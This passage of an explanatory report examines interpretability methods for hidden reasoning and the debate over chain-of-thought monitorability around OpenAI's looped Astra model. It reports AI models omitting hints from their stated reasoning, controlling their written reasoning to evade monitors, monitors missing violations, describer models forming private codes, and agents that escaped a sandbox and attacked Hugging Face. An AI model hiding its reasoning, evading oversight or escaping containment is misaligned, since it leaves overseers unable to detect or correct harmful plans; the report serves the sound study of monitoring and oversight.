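Sutter and colleagues also showed this in practice. In one task, a model reads that two people found something and that one of them gave it to the other, and it must complete the sentence with the recipient's name. Language models with random weights can't do this, yet with a flexible map, the researchers reached 100% interchange intervention accuracy on such models for an algorithm that solves the task. In a small network trained to compare pairs of items, rotations had seemed to show which layers held the intermediate results. With flexible maps, the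 match was nearly perfect in every layer, so it no longer indicated where those results were held.

One response is to allow only rotations or other linear maps. In the naming task, linear maps came close to a perfect match only once the model was fully trained, as one would hope. But a network may store some information in a form that no linear map can isolate, and excluding more flexible maps would hide the unfamiliar representations that matter most here. Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to choose how much flexibility to allow.

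*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) instead accepts that a contrived map shows the network implementing the algorithm in a minimal sense, since researchers can use the map to control the network's answers. It argues that the map still lacks explanatory value, because a good explanation should also predict how the network will handle new kinds of input. Suppose a network decides whether a price lies between two limits. If the variables found with prices in Canadian dollars still work when the prices are in Turkish lira, the researcher has probably found something the network itself relies on.

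Sutter and colleagues also point out that their theorem doesn't guarantee a map that can be learned from limited data or that works on new inputs. This is the best answer to the objection, but the new inputs have to differ from the training examples in some way that is irrelevant to the proposed algorithm. More examples of the same kind are not enough, because Sutter and colleagues got perfect scores for random networks on examples held out of training.

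### When a successful swap misleads

Even a linear map can give misleading results. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes swaps that succeed by joining two unrelated directions in a hidden state.

Suppose one coordinate of a model's state is −1 when the subject of a sentence is a man and +1 when it is a woman, and has no influence on the verb. A second coordinate controls the verb, which is "is" below zero and "are" above it. Since "the man" and "the woman" are both singular, their states might be (−1, −0.5) and (1, −0.5). A researcher now replaces the man's component along the diagonal between the two coordinates with the woman's. The states differ by (2, 0), and the part of this difference along the diagonal is (1, 1). Adding it to the man's state gives (0, 0.5), and the model writes "The man next to the counter are". The swap pushed the difference in gender into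 the verb coordinate, so the researcher could wrongly conclude that the model has a rule that women take plural verbs.

The researchers found a linear map that did much the same in Pythia-1B, a real language model. The more worrying case is the carry in Llama 3.1 8B, which gets 99.1% of two-digit sums right. Rotations alone had failed to find a carry there. Adding a linear map on just two coordinates was enough to make the swaps work. But when the researchers deleted those two dimensions altogether, the model still got 98.8% of the sums right. So a swap that changes 91 to 81 is weaker evidence for a carried 1 than it seems. Kantamneni and Tegmark had already found that GPT-J's mistakes don't look like failed carrying, and Llama may not carry either. (A model can sometimes compensate for a deleted part, so the deletion is strong evidence and not proof.)

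Sutter and colleagues also looked at where ordinary states lie. They moved the state to points across the plane of the two coordinates and recorded how the output changed. For a genuine feature, such as whether the subject is singular or plural, each group of sentences lay in the region that produces the matching verb form. For the carry, both groups of sums lay in a region where the output didn't change, and the direction separating the groups was perpendicular to the one that changed the answer.

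Méloux and colleagues recommend a further test, which is to interfere with the parts of the network that the explanation leaves out. If they really are irrelevant, changing them should make no difference. In the simulated systems, intervention-based scores were reliable only when they included this test. The researchers' own score, the causal abstraction error, is in essence

CAE = average of *D*(what the explanation predicts, what the system does),

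where *D* measures disagreement and the average runs over random interventions, including those on the omitted parts. It passed every test on all ten systems and could settle after as few as 30 interventions. It should also help to expose a false carry, because the model's real method of finding the tens digit would show up outside the two chosen dimensions. But Méloux and colleagues built the map between each system and its explanation by hand. In a language model someone has to learn that map, and the problem of flexibility returns.

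### Following the state as it changes

Looped models and models with continuous thoughts produce a series of states, *s*<sub>1</sub>, *s*<sub>2</sub>, *s*<sub>3</sub> and so on. A dynamical analysis describes the kind of path these states follow. The simplest measurement is the size of each step, ‖*s<sub>i</sub>* − *s*<sub>*i*−1</sub>‖.

- If the steps shrink towards zero, the state is approaching a fixed point.
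- If the steps stay large but *s*<sub>*i*+*k*</sub> is always close to *s<sub>i</sub>*, the state is going round a cycle of length *k*.
- If the state keeps moving and doesn't return, it is drifting.

The researcher can also disturb the state slightly and see whether it recovers. These methods don't require knowing what the state means, and they can show when a computation settles, how sensitive it is to disturbance and whether extra loops are likely to help.

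Tracking how a network's internal state moves can't show what the network is computing, or whether the movement affects the answer. For example, a state might turn by 36° on each loop and return to its starting point after ten. The network might be using the rotation to count loops, or the rotation might be a by-product that no later computation depends on. To find out, a researcher could turn the state forward by an extra 36° and check whether the network then behaves as if it had run one more loop. A state that has stopped moving is just as ambiguous, because the network may be stuck rather than finished.

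It therefore makes sense to measure how much a thought influences the answer before measuring how it changes between steps. Aswal and colleagues did this for Coconut and CODI. Thoughts with little influence were often nearly the same from one step to the next, while influential ones changed in a more structured way. Since a few directions account for most of that influence, plotting the path of the whole state could easily hide the changes that affect the answer.

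### Tests borrowed from animal and infant research

Animals and infants can't explain their reasoning, so psychologists infer it from behavior. The surprise test on V-JEPA came from this tradition, and transfer tests are another useful method borrowed from it.

*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* describes a hypothetical child who sees two shapes and two faces, and has to say whether the relation between the shapes (same or different) matches the relation between the facial expressions. If the child has learned to compare relations, the same method should work when arrows pointing up or down replace the faces. If the child, or an AI system given the same test, can tell up from down but still fails, it has learned something narrower, perhaps only what "same" means for faces.

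A battery is a set of such tasks that look different but should all be solvable by the same method. It also needs tasks on which simpler methods would fail. Clever Hans, a horse in early twentieth-century Germany, tapped out answers to arithmetic problems with his hoof by picking up unconscious signals from people who knew the answers. A language model can similarly rely on the wording of a question or the order of the options. Its training data may also include descriptions of the classic experiments, so the tasks have to be new.

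Researchers could test whether a model relies on words by giving it the same puzzle with shapes that are easy to name, such as a red circle and a blue square, and with shapes that are hard to name, such as two irregular blobs in slightly different greens. They would first check that the model can tell the blobs apart, since otherwise it could fail for that reason alone. A much lower score on the blobs would suggest that the model relies on names. Similar scores would suggest that it can solve the puzzle without them, though it might have made up its own descriptions, such as "the one with the longer tail".

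Behavioural tests can show how general an ability is and rule out some explanations of it. But two networks that use quite different methods internally might pass all the same tests, so the results are most useful for deciding which algorithms to look for inside the network.

### Teaching a concept without naming it

A concept that helps someone else solve new problems must have some content, even if it has no name. The AlphaZero study relied on this reasoning when it taught grandmasters using example positions without explanations. The same procedure can work wherever the learner's answers can be marked reliably.

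A learner can succeed without picking up the intended concept, so a control group should study equally difficult examples selected with an unrelated direction in the hidden states. Failure is even harder to interpret, because there may have been too few examples or the learner may have been too weak.

The method could also test whether words are enough if it added a group of learners who received the best explanation anyone could write, no examples, and the same study time. If they did as well as the learners who saw examples, the concept would be expressible in words. If they did worse, it might still be expressible, since people learn many skills that can be described, such as tying a knot, faster from examples.

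### Sending a state through text

A more direct way to measure what words leave out is to force a state through them. **The following is a proposed experiment, and all its numbers are invented.**

The model solves 1,000 maths problems without writing any steps. Researchers save its hidden state at a chosen layer and set of positions. A second model, the describer, receives only this state and describes it in at most 30 words. A third model, the reader, receives only the description and tries to rebuild the state. The researchers then put the rebuilt state back into the first model and let it finish the problem.

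Two comparisons give the result a scale. With its state intact, the model solves 80% of the problems. When the researchers replace the state with the average over many problems, which removes the information about this one, the model solves 30%. (An average is better than a row of zeros, which might disrupt the model merely by being unfamiliar.) With the rebuilt state it solves 65%. The share of the lost accuracy that the description recovers is

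(65 − 30) / (80 − 30) = 35 / 50 = 70%.

With 1,000 problems, and assuming the three scores are independent, the 95% interval would be about 63% to 77%. Seddik and Fard use the same kind of scale to audit latent thoughts, but their test replaces text with a vector rather than the reverse.

A figure of 70% means little without controls.

| State the model receives | Problems solved | Share recovered |
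|---|---|---|
| Intact | 80% | 100% |
| Average over many problems | 30% | 0% |
| Rebuilt from its own description | 65% | 70% |
| Rebuilt from another problem's description | 38% | 16% |
| Rebuilt from a paraphrase | 62% | 64% |
| Rebuilt by an independent reader | 55% | 50% |

The reader might produce a helpful state regardless of the text's content, such as one that prepares the model to do arithmetic. When the researchers shuffle the descriptions between problems, the model still recovers 16% of the lost accuracy, so only the other 54 percentage points of the recovery depend on having the right description for the problem.

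Another model paraphrases each description, keeping the meaning but changing the words. If the information is in the meaning, the share should change little, and here it falls only from 70% to 64%. A large fall would suggest that the describer had encoded information in the choice or order of words.

The descriptions need a length limit because, with unlimited space, the describer could write out the state's numbers one by one. The researchers would repeat the experiment with limits of 10, 30 and 100 words and see how quickly the share rises as the limit increases.

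Because the describer and the reader train together, as in a natural language autoencoder, they could develop a private code. A second reader, trained on ordinary descriptions and never with this describer, would not have learned that code. Its share, 50%, could be lower because some of the first reader's 70% depended on the code, or because the second reader is less skilled. To find out, the researchers could delete suspicious words from the descriptions. If removing "nurse" from the description of a problem about apples lowers the first reader's share but not the second's, the word was carrying a hidden meaning.

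The score could also be misleadingly high if the describer worked out the answer from the state and wrote it down, because the model would then not have to solve the rest of the problem. The researchers could forbid any mention of the answer. A better check would be to edit a single step in the description, such as the 40 in Carmen's puzzle problem, rebuild the state from the edited description and see whether the model's answer changes to match.

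### What the missing 30% means

The missing 30% could be wordless thought, but there are more ordinary explanations. The describer may have left out something that is easy to say, or the reader may have interpreted the description correctly but rebuilt the state badly. Thirty words may have been too few. The rebuilt state may also contain the right information in a slightly unusual form that later layers handle poorly. All of these lower the score in the same way as content that can't be put into words.

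The researchers can narrow down the cause of the gap. They could train a better describer and see whether the gap shrinks. They could also have a person write an accurate description of a well-understood state and give it to the reader. If the rebuilt state still performs badly, the problem is in the reader. A third test is to let the reader rebuild states from a short list of numbers with about the same capacity as 30 words. If that recovered 95%, the limit on information would not explain the gap, which would have something to do with words in particular or with how this describer uses them.

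A high share that survives the controls shows that a description was good enough for these problems, while a low share shows only that this translator failed. Even a share of 100% wouldn't show that the model thinks in words, since words can also accurately describe a photograph, which isn't made of words.

### Test models with known contents

Researchers can check a translator by trying it on a state whose contents they already know. If the same describer and reader also recover only 72% from a model whose states are known to hold only a few ordinary numbers, the missing 30% in the first experiment needs no special explanation. If they recover 98% there, the gap is more likely to need one.

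Méloux and colleagues cite an example of why such checks matter. In 2017, Jonas and Kording applied standard neuroscience methods to a simple microprocessor, which engineers had designed and fully understood. The methods did not reveal how it was organised in any meaningful way.

Researchers can set a transformer's weights, by hand or with a compiler, so that it carries out a small program they have written. Zhu, Hao and colleagues constructed one such model, a two-layer transformer that searches graphs. A good method for translating its internal state into words should list every node mixed into that state. If a method reports only the most likely node, researchers can see that it misses the others. A harder test model could hold something with no ready name, such as a precise position on a circle of colours. Researchers would then know exactly what a verbal description had left out.

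Tests should also include models with nothing to find. Sutter and colleagues' networks with random weights served this purpose, as did Méloux and colleagues' broken explanations. Researchers can also add a neuron that records some fact but has no outgoing connections, so any method that reports the model using that fact is wrong.

A method that works on hand-built test networks may not work on trained language models. Hand-built networks tend to be small and tidy, while a trained language model may do the same thing in several overlapping ways. But if a method fails on a network whose workings are already known, there is little reason to trust it on one whose workings are unknown.

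### Latent steps with a fixed vocabulary

Designers can make a model's reasoning steps easier to read from the start, instead of deciphering vectors afterwards. *Why Struggle with Continuous Latents?* (Chang, Liu and colleagues, June 2026) proposes one such design. It adds a fixed list of 10,000 codes to the model's ordinary vocabulary, and the model reasons in those codes. The paper's lead author also led the study that called continuous thoughts "reasoning blueprints".

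The codes come from pictures of text. The researchers turn about a million written solutions into images and pass them through the encoder of DeepSeek-OCR2, a model for reading documents, which compresses each page into a short series of vectors. They then replace each vector *h* with the nearest entry *c<sub>k</sub>* in the list,

*k* = argmin<sub>*k*</sub> ‖*h* + ε − *c<sub>k</sub>*‖,

where ε is a little random noise that encourages the system to use more of the list. Training adjusts the entries so that a decoder can recover the written solution from the codes alone. The language model first learns how the codes relate to text, then learns to produce codes between a question and its answer, and finally improves through reinforcement learning. Because each step is one item from a list, it can train in the same way as on ordinary text, without the slow one-at-a-time passes that Coconut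 needs.

| | School maths (GSM8K), Qwen3-4B | Harder maths (MATH-500), Qwen3-VL-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Written steps | 83.1%, 120 tokens | 69.4%, 311 tokens |
| Discrete codes | 62.2%, 6.5 codes | 54.0%, 29.5 codes |
| Immediate answer | 27.4% | 33.5% |

The codes recover much of the benefit of written reasoning in about a tenth of the length or less. Chang and colleagues also report that the codes far outperform continuous thoughts, but this comparison is doubtful. On GSM8K with Llama 3.2 1B, the codes scored 43.4%. Chang and colleagues give CODI 13.3%, a figure taken from other papers, but CODI's developers reported 55.6%, though the training set-ups may differ.

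Codes are useful for studying hidden reasoning mainly because they are discrete. Each is chosen from a set of 10,000, so it carries at most 13.3 bits. Researchers can count how often a code occurs, collect the problems in which it appears, and swap it for another without first finding a direction in the model's activations. Cutting the reasoning off after four codes lowered average accuracy by 12.4 points, so the later codes evidently matter.

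The decoder turns the codes back into sentences, with mixed results. One problem asks how many metres James runs in a week if he does three 60-metre sprints three times a week. The decoded reasoning had the correct arithmetic, 3 × 60 = 180 and 180 × 3 = 540, but gave the distances in miles. The decoder sees only the codes, so the numbers must have come from them or from a lucky guess. In another problem, the decoder changed Eliza to Ethan and her overtime to "extra comic pays". Chang and colleagues consider such errors inconsequential. The errors matter more when the goal is to learn what the model was thinking, because a reader who doesn't know the question can't tell which details the decoder made up.

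During reinforcement learning, a separate frozen model reads the decoded text and tries to answer the question, and the first model gets part of its reward if that answer is right. This is a version of the second reader, and it raised accuracy on GSM8K from 59.6% to 63.3% in one of the models. But the frozen model is also given the question, so it can sometimes answer correctly even when the decoded text is useless. The reward would be a better check on readability if it counted only the problems that the frozen model can't solve without the text.

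The best evidence that the codes mean what the decoder writes would come from swapping them. If replacing the codes for 60 metres with those for 70 changed the answer from 540 to 630, that would be evidence that the model uses the quantity in the decoded step to reach its answer. Even then, the design would be poorly suited to studying wordless thought, because every code began as a compressed piece of a written solution.

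## What is gained and lost when reasoning moves out of text?

A company that builds language models has to decide how much of a model's reasoning should appear as text. Generating the text takes time and money, but it lets people check what the model is doing. This trade-off mostly interested researchers with small experimental models until September 2026, when a news report claimed that OpenAI's new flagship, GPT-6 Astra, does more of its thinking between tokens.

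### The case for leaving text behind

The main attraction of reasoning in vectors is efficiency, because the model can skip tokens that only keep its sentences fluent. On school maths, for example, LOTUS was as accurate as reasoning in full written sentences and took about a seventh of the time. Coconut was also more efficient, but it was less accurate.

Looping also saves memory, which Understanding AI's *OpenAI’s ironic credibility problem* says makes a model cheaper to deploy. Kahn (2026) goes further in *AI experts worry OpenAI's Astra model may be a dangerous step*, saying that looping reduces the computing power needed for each prompt. That can be true only if looping shortens the written reasoning enough to offset the computation the loops add, because a repeated layer takes as much computation to run as a new one.

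Proponents also hope that models will reason better in vectors than in text, since a vector could represent a shape or several options at once. This benefit is still mostly hypothetical for language models.

A model can become safer overall while its reasoning becomes harder to read. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with Astra on 3 September, reports that Astra is better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, at staying within its authorised scope. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as Sol. If a model rarely tries to do anything harmful, it matters less that people can't follow all its reasoning. But if the monitor that raised those flags relied partly on written reasoning, a model that writes less about its misbehaviour would also get fewer flags.

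### The case for keeping it readable

When a model has to write down its intermediate steps, someone can notice a harmful plan before the model acts on it. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni et al., 2025) calls this a unique opportunity for AI safety, but an imperfect and possibly fragile one. The paper, whose co-authors include researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, recommends that developers consider how their design decisions affect monitorability, which is roughly how well a monitor, often another AI model, can tell what a model is doing or planning.

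Serial depth matters here because a model can leave a motive out of its text more easily than it can leave out the steps of its reasoning. If a plan takes more dependent steps than the model can complete in one forward pass, some of the plan has to go through text. The more a model can work out between tokens, the weaker this protection against hidden planning becomes.

There is good evidence that written reasoning is useful for oversight. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* reports that monitoring a model's chain of thought can be far more effective than monitoring only its actions and outputs. Written reasoning also helped investigators after several OpenAI models autonomously attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July 2026. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network told Kahn that reading the models' chains of thought was one of the only ways to piece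 together what had happened.

### An incomplete record

A third view is that written reasoning was never a full record, so people need to read internal states regardless of what companies decide about text. Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026) ("AI writes false justifications for its own answers") collects some of the evidence. In 2025, Anthropic researchers added hints to test questions. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in 25% of cases on average and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. But text that omits a hint can still be useful. Zaman and Srivastava found that a hint can shape the written steps without being mentioned in them.

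Written reasoning can even make a monitor worse at catching violations. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, check records of GPT-6 Astra in a security simulation. The monitor missed 19% of the violations when it saw only actions, and 51% when it also saw the full written reasoning. Perhaps the reasoning included innocent-sounding explanations for suspicious actions, but OpenAI's technical documentation doesn't explain the difference or give the number of records compared. Two models from the same family may also share blind spots, so a monitor from another company might have done better.

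The third view is right that text is not enough, but the alternatives can't yet replace it. The J-lens can reveal some assessments before a model writes them, but nobody knows how many it misses. Understanding AI says that research on model internals has so far produced few practical techniques for supervising behaviour. *Astra is hard to monitor*, a post on the forum LessWrong, says no backup plan looks promising.

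Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* describes a system OpenAI already uses, in which probes look for patterns in a model's internal activity and other models then review its reasoning and tool use. When OpenAI replayed the July attack, this system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped their sandbox, more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. The replay doesn't show how much the probes contributed, and OpenAI already knew what kind of incident it was looking for.

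Text also helps researchers develop tools that might replace it as a way to study a model's reasoning. Dilgren and Wiegreffe could check what they decoded from continuous thoughts because they could compare it with written solutions. If models stopped writing their steps before such tools were reliable, researchers would have more trouble testing the tools.

### What OpenAI confirmed about Astra

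On 1 September 2026, the technology publication The Information reported that Astra uses recurrent depth, also called looping. The claim came from an unnamed source "with knowledge of Astra's development", according to *What’s neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* (Hashim, 2026). Ryan Greenblatt, the chief scientist of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, wrote that the news, if true, might be the "single worst development for AI security/safety to date".

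Redwood's chief executive, Buck Shlegeris, was also extremely worried. But in remarks quoted in Infobae's *Por qué Astra, la nueva IA de OpenAi, preocupa a expertos* (2026) ("Why Astra, OpenAI's new AI, worries experts"), he said he didn't know whether Astra was much less monitorable than earlier models. He feared what could come next, since OpenAI could now massively increase the recurrence and destroy monitorability altogether. Several experts told Kahn that they worried more about the precedent than about Astra itself. Mynet's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zekâ tekniği endişe yarattı* ("OpenAI's new AI technique has caused concern") reports, citing The Information, that Anthropic and Google DeepMind have also discussed the technique.

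Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, replied that the company cares deeply about monitoring chains of thought. He said the depth of Astra's computation was "within a factor of two of GPT-4", a model from 2023. He expected monitoring to become harder, but for reasons that don't depend on architectural changes. When Hashim's publication asked for more detail, OpenAI referred it back to this statement.

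| Claim about Astra | Basis |
|---|---|
| Its written reasoning is less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol's | OpenAI's own tests |
| Its depth is within a factor of two of GPT-4's | Pachocki's statement, which gives neither figure |
| It repeats some of its layers | An unnamed source; Pachocki did not deny it |
| Looping made it less monitorable | An inference by Understanding AI and others |

The third claim is probably true. Kahn reports that Pachocki and several colleagues criticised The Information for causing undue alarm, saying that OpenAI had limited its use of looping to keep the reasoning legible. If Kahn's account is accurate, they accepted that Astra loops. A few days later, Raschka still called the architecture a rumour.

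### Is a loop worse than a layer?

Scott Alexander, on his blog Astral Codex Ten, argues that modest looping might not be alarming. Suppose a harmful plan takes 1,000 layers' worth of processing. A model with 100 layers would have to write something down at least nine times before finishing the plan, and a monitor could catch it. Running the 100 layers ten times per token would remove those opportunities, but so would building an ordinary model with 1,000 layers. The risk therefore depends on the total depth between tokens. Companies have added layers for years without anyone objecting, from 48 in GPT-2 to 96 in GPT-3. If GPT-4 had 120 layers and Astra has the equivalent of 180 (both numbers are Alexander's guesses), the 60 repeated layers are no more dangerous than 60 new ones would be.

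This seems right, and it implies that looping is a poor test of whether a model is dangerous. But Shlegeris worries about how easily the depth could increase from here. A company that already loops its model can add more loops without storing any new weights, whereas it would need memory for every one of 1,000 real layers.

Alexander gives two reasons why companies don't loop without limit. Models learn to reason largely from text that people wrote, and there is no comparable supply of reasoning in vectors. Extra loops also use computation that could have produced more tokens. With a budget of 96,000 layer-steps, for example, a model with a depth of 120 can write 800 tokens, while a model with a depth of 240 can write 400. The longest possible chain of dependent steps is the same for both, but the second model gives a monitor half as much text to read. Looping therefore makes oversight harder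 even when it adds no total depth.

It is also hard to know how reassuring Pachocki's factor of two should be. OpenAI has never published GPT-4's depth, so outsiders can't convert the ratio into a number of layers. Doubling the depth can also more than double how much reasoning a model does without writing it out. In the ideal case, a network that merges shuffles in pairs can combine about 1,000 of them in ten rounds and about a million in twenty, though trained models fall far short of this.

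### Why Astra is harder to monitor

OpenAI's own tests leave little doubt that Astra is harder to monitor than earlier models. Its documentation, as quoted by Understanding AI, describes a "substantial decrease" in monitorability. Astra is less likely to write down incriminating information and better at controlling what it writes. As recently as March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* had treated the lack of such control as reassuring. OpenAI notes that its concerns about evasion come largely from tests in which it told Astra to evade monitoring, which is different from a model deciding to do so unprompted.

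Astra also needs written steps less often. In one independent test, cited by Understanding AI, its odds of completing a reasoning task without written steps were 8.6 times those of the next best model, Anthropic's Fable 5.1. If Fable solved half of the tasks, Astra would solve about 90%.

In November, OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) looked for causes. Korbak is among its authors, with a note that he did the work while at OpenAI. The study used two indirect measures of monitorability:

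- How well a model reasons without writing. This improved as base models got better at predicting text, and also with "some architectural changes".
- How well a model can control what it writes. Reinforcement learning and training on text from other models can increase this.

The researchers call both measures imperfect. Inc. Russia reports that in some tests, models with more control over their writing were no better at evading a monitor. OpenAI still concludes that models will become harder to monitor through their text as they become more capable.

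These findings partly support Pachocki, since better text prediction and more reinforcement learning would reduce monitorability even in a model without looping. But they also include architecture among the causes, which his statement had played down. None of these accounts shows how much of Astra's decline was due to looping. A direct test would train three small models on the same data: a shallow one, a deep one, and one that matches the deep model's depth by looping. If the deep and looped models were equally hard to monitor, Alexander's argument would hold. If the looped model were harder to monitor, repeating layers would have an effect beyond the depth it adds.

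OpenAI and AISI have both found a decline. In December, AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reported that several of the properties that make AI systems monitorable were weakening in its tests of unreleased models.

### Proposals for disclosure

Korbak and colleagues (2025) asked developers to measure and report monitorability. The EU's code of practice already turns that request into a filing to the AI Office, the EU body that oversees general-purpose models, according to Constantin's *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (2026). Such reporting can be useful even when it reveals a problem. After OpenAI disclosed that it had accidentally graded models' written reasoning during training, Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* judged that the company's evidence removed about 80% of the extra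 concern the incident would otherwise have caused.

The drawback is that a monitorability score depends on the monitor, the task and what the monitor gets to see. AISI's 19% and 51%, for example, came from the same two models. A company could choose conditions that flatter its models, or train them to do well only on the test.

Serial depth is harder to manipulate because the model's design determines it. Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah showed how to calculate an upper limit on it, so a developer could publish that figure, whereas Pachocki gave a ratio. Companies may object that the figure would reveal trade secrets. It could also be misleading, since two models with the same depth could differ greatly in the reasoning they do without writing it out.

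Confidential inspection would deal with the secrecy objection. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by Mowshowitz, describes agreements that OpenAI signed with four outside organisations on 16 November. The organisations can see source code, training data and unfinished models when an assessment requires it. That would be enough to calculate a depth and publish only a rough range. One of the four, Apollo Research, will test whether OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind an attempt to subvert its safeguards. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, but not findings that are merely unfavourable. Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of assessors but says they have less than the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September.

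### Proposals for limits

The strictest proposal is in a joint letter by Korbak, Balesni and Jasmine Wang, three safety researchers whom OpenAI dismissed around the start of October. The letter, quoted by Understanding AI, asks companies not to do anything that further reduces monitorability while they rely on it for safety. Korbak and Balesni say they had been raising concerns about monitorability inside the company, and Korbak believes this is why he lost his job. OpenAI says the three mishandled sensitive information and that the dismissals had nothing to do with raising safety concerns.

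This rule covers every cause of the decline, which is an advantage but also makes it very demanding. If better text prediction alone makes models harder to monitor, the rule could halt most progress on language models until another form of oversight is ready. The letter's signatories might accept that, but a company with competitors would find it hard to do so alone.

Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, wrote on X that OpenAI seemed to be violating one of the industry's few red lines. A ban on loops would be easier to define, but as Alexander points out, a company could still reach the same depth with ordinary layers.

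A cap on the number of steps between readable tokens would avoid this problem. It would also separate modest looping from continuous thoughts, as the following figures for an 80-layer model show.

| Design | Longest chain of layer-steps before a readable token |
|---|---|
| Ordinary transformer | 80 |
| Every layer run twice | 160 |
| Six continuous thoughts | 560 |
| 1,000 continuous thoughts | 80,080 |

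A cap of 300, for example, would permit the first two designs and exclude the others. Any exact number would be arbitrary, since nobody knows how many steps a dangerous plan takes. The cap would also miss changes that come from training, because a model could stay within it and still learn to do more of its reasoning silently or to reveal less in what it writes. The cap makes most sense as a barrier against very deep hidden reasoning, used alongside direct tests of monitorability.

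Another option is to use more computation to keep reasoning readable. Inc. Russia describes earlier OpenAI research in which a smaller model with a long chain of thought sometimes matched a larger model with a short one. The smaller model was easier to monitor but needed more computation. A company could accept the extra computation for its riskiest uses, such as agents that run code without supervision, and use faster models elsewhere.

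OpenAI has so far preferred to decide case by case. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) says that the company evaluates monitorability during training and before deployment, and that it has held back models, including GPT-6.1 Astra, when it needed more time to meet its safety standards. Deciding case by case lets strong safeguards of one kind make up for weak ones of another, which a fixed cap cannot do. But it leaves the company to judge how much monitorability is enough while it competes with others to release models.

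Any voluntary limit is vulnerable to that competition. In the remarks Infobae reports, Mowshowitz suggests that regulation may be necessary to prevent a race to the bottom between laboratories. Pachocki seems to share some of this concern. Mint's *OpenAI chief scientist warns future AI could manipulate, bargain with or blackmail* quotes him as writing that no lab has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at maximum speed for much longer, and he hopes for voluntary slowdowns until there are shared safety standards. A legal limit would bind every company, but regulators would need access to each model's design to enforce it. A law that only required models to explain their decisions would be much weaker, because a model can learn to write a plausible explanation that has little to do with how it reached its answer.
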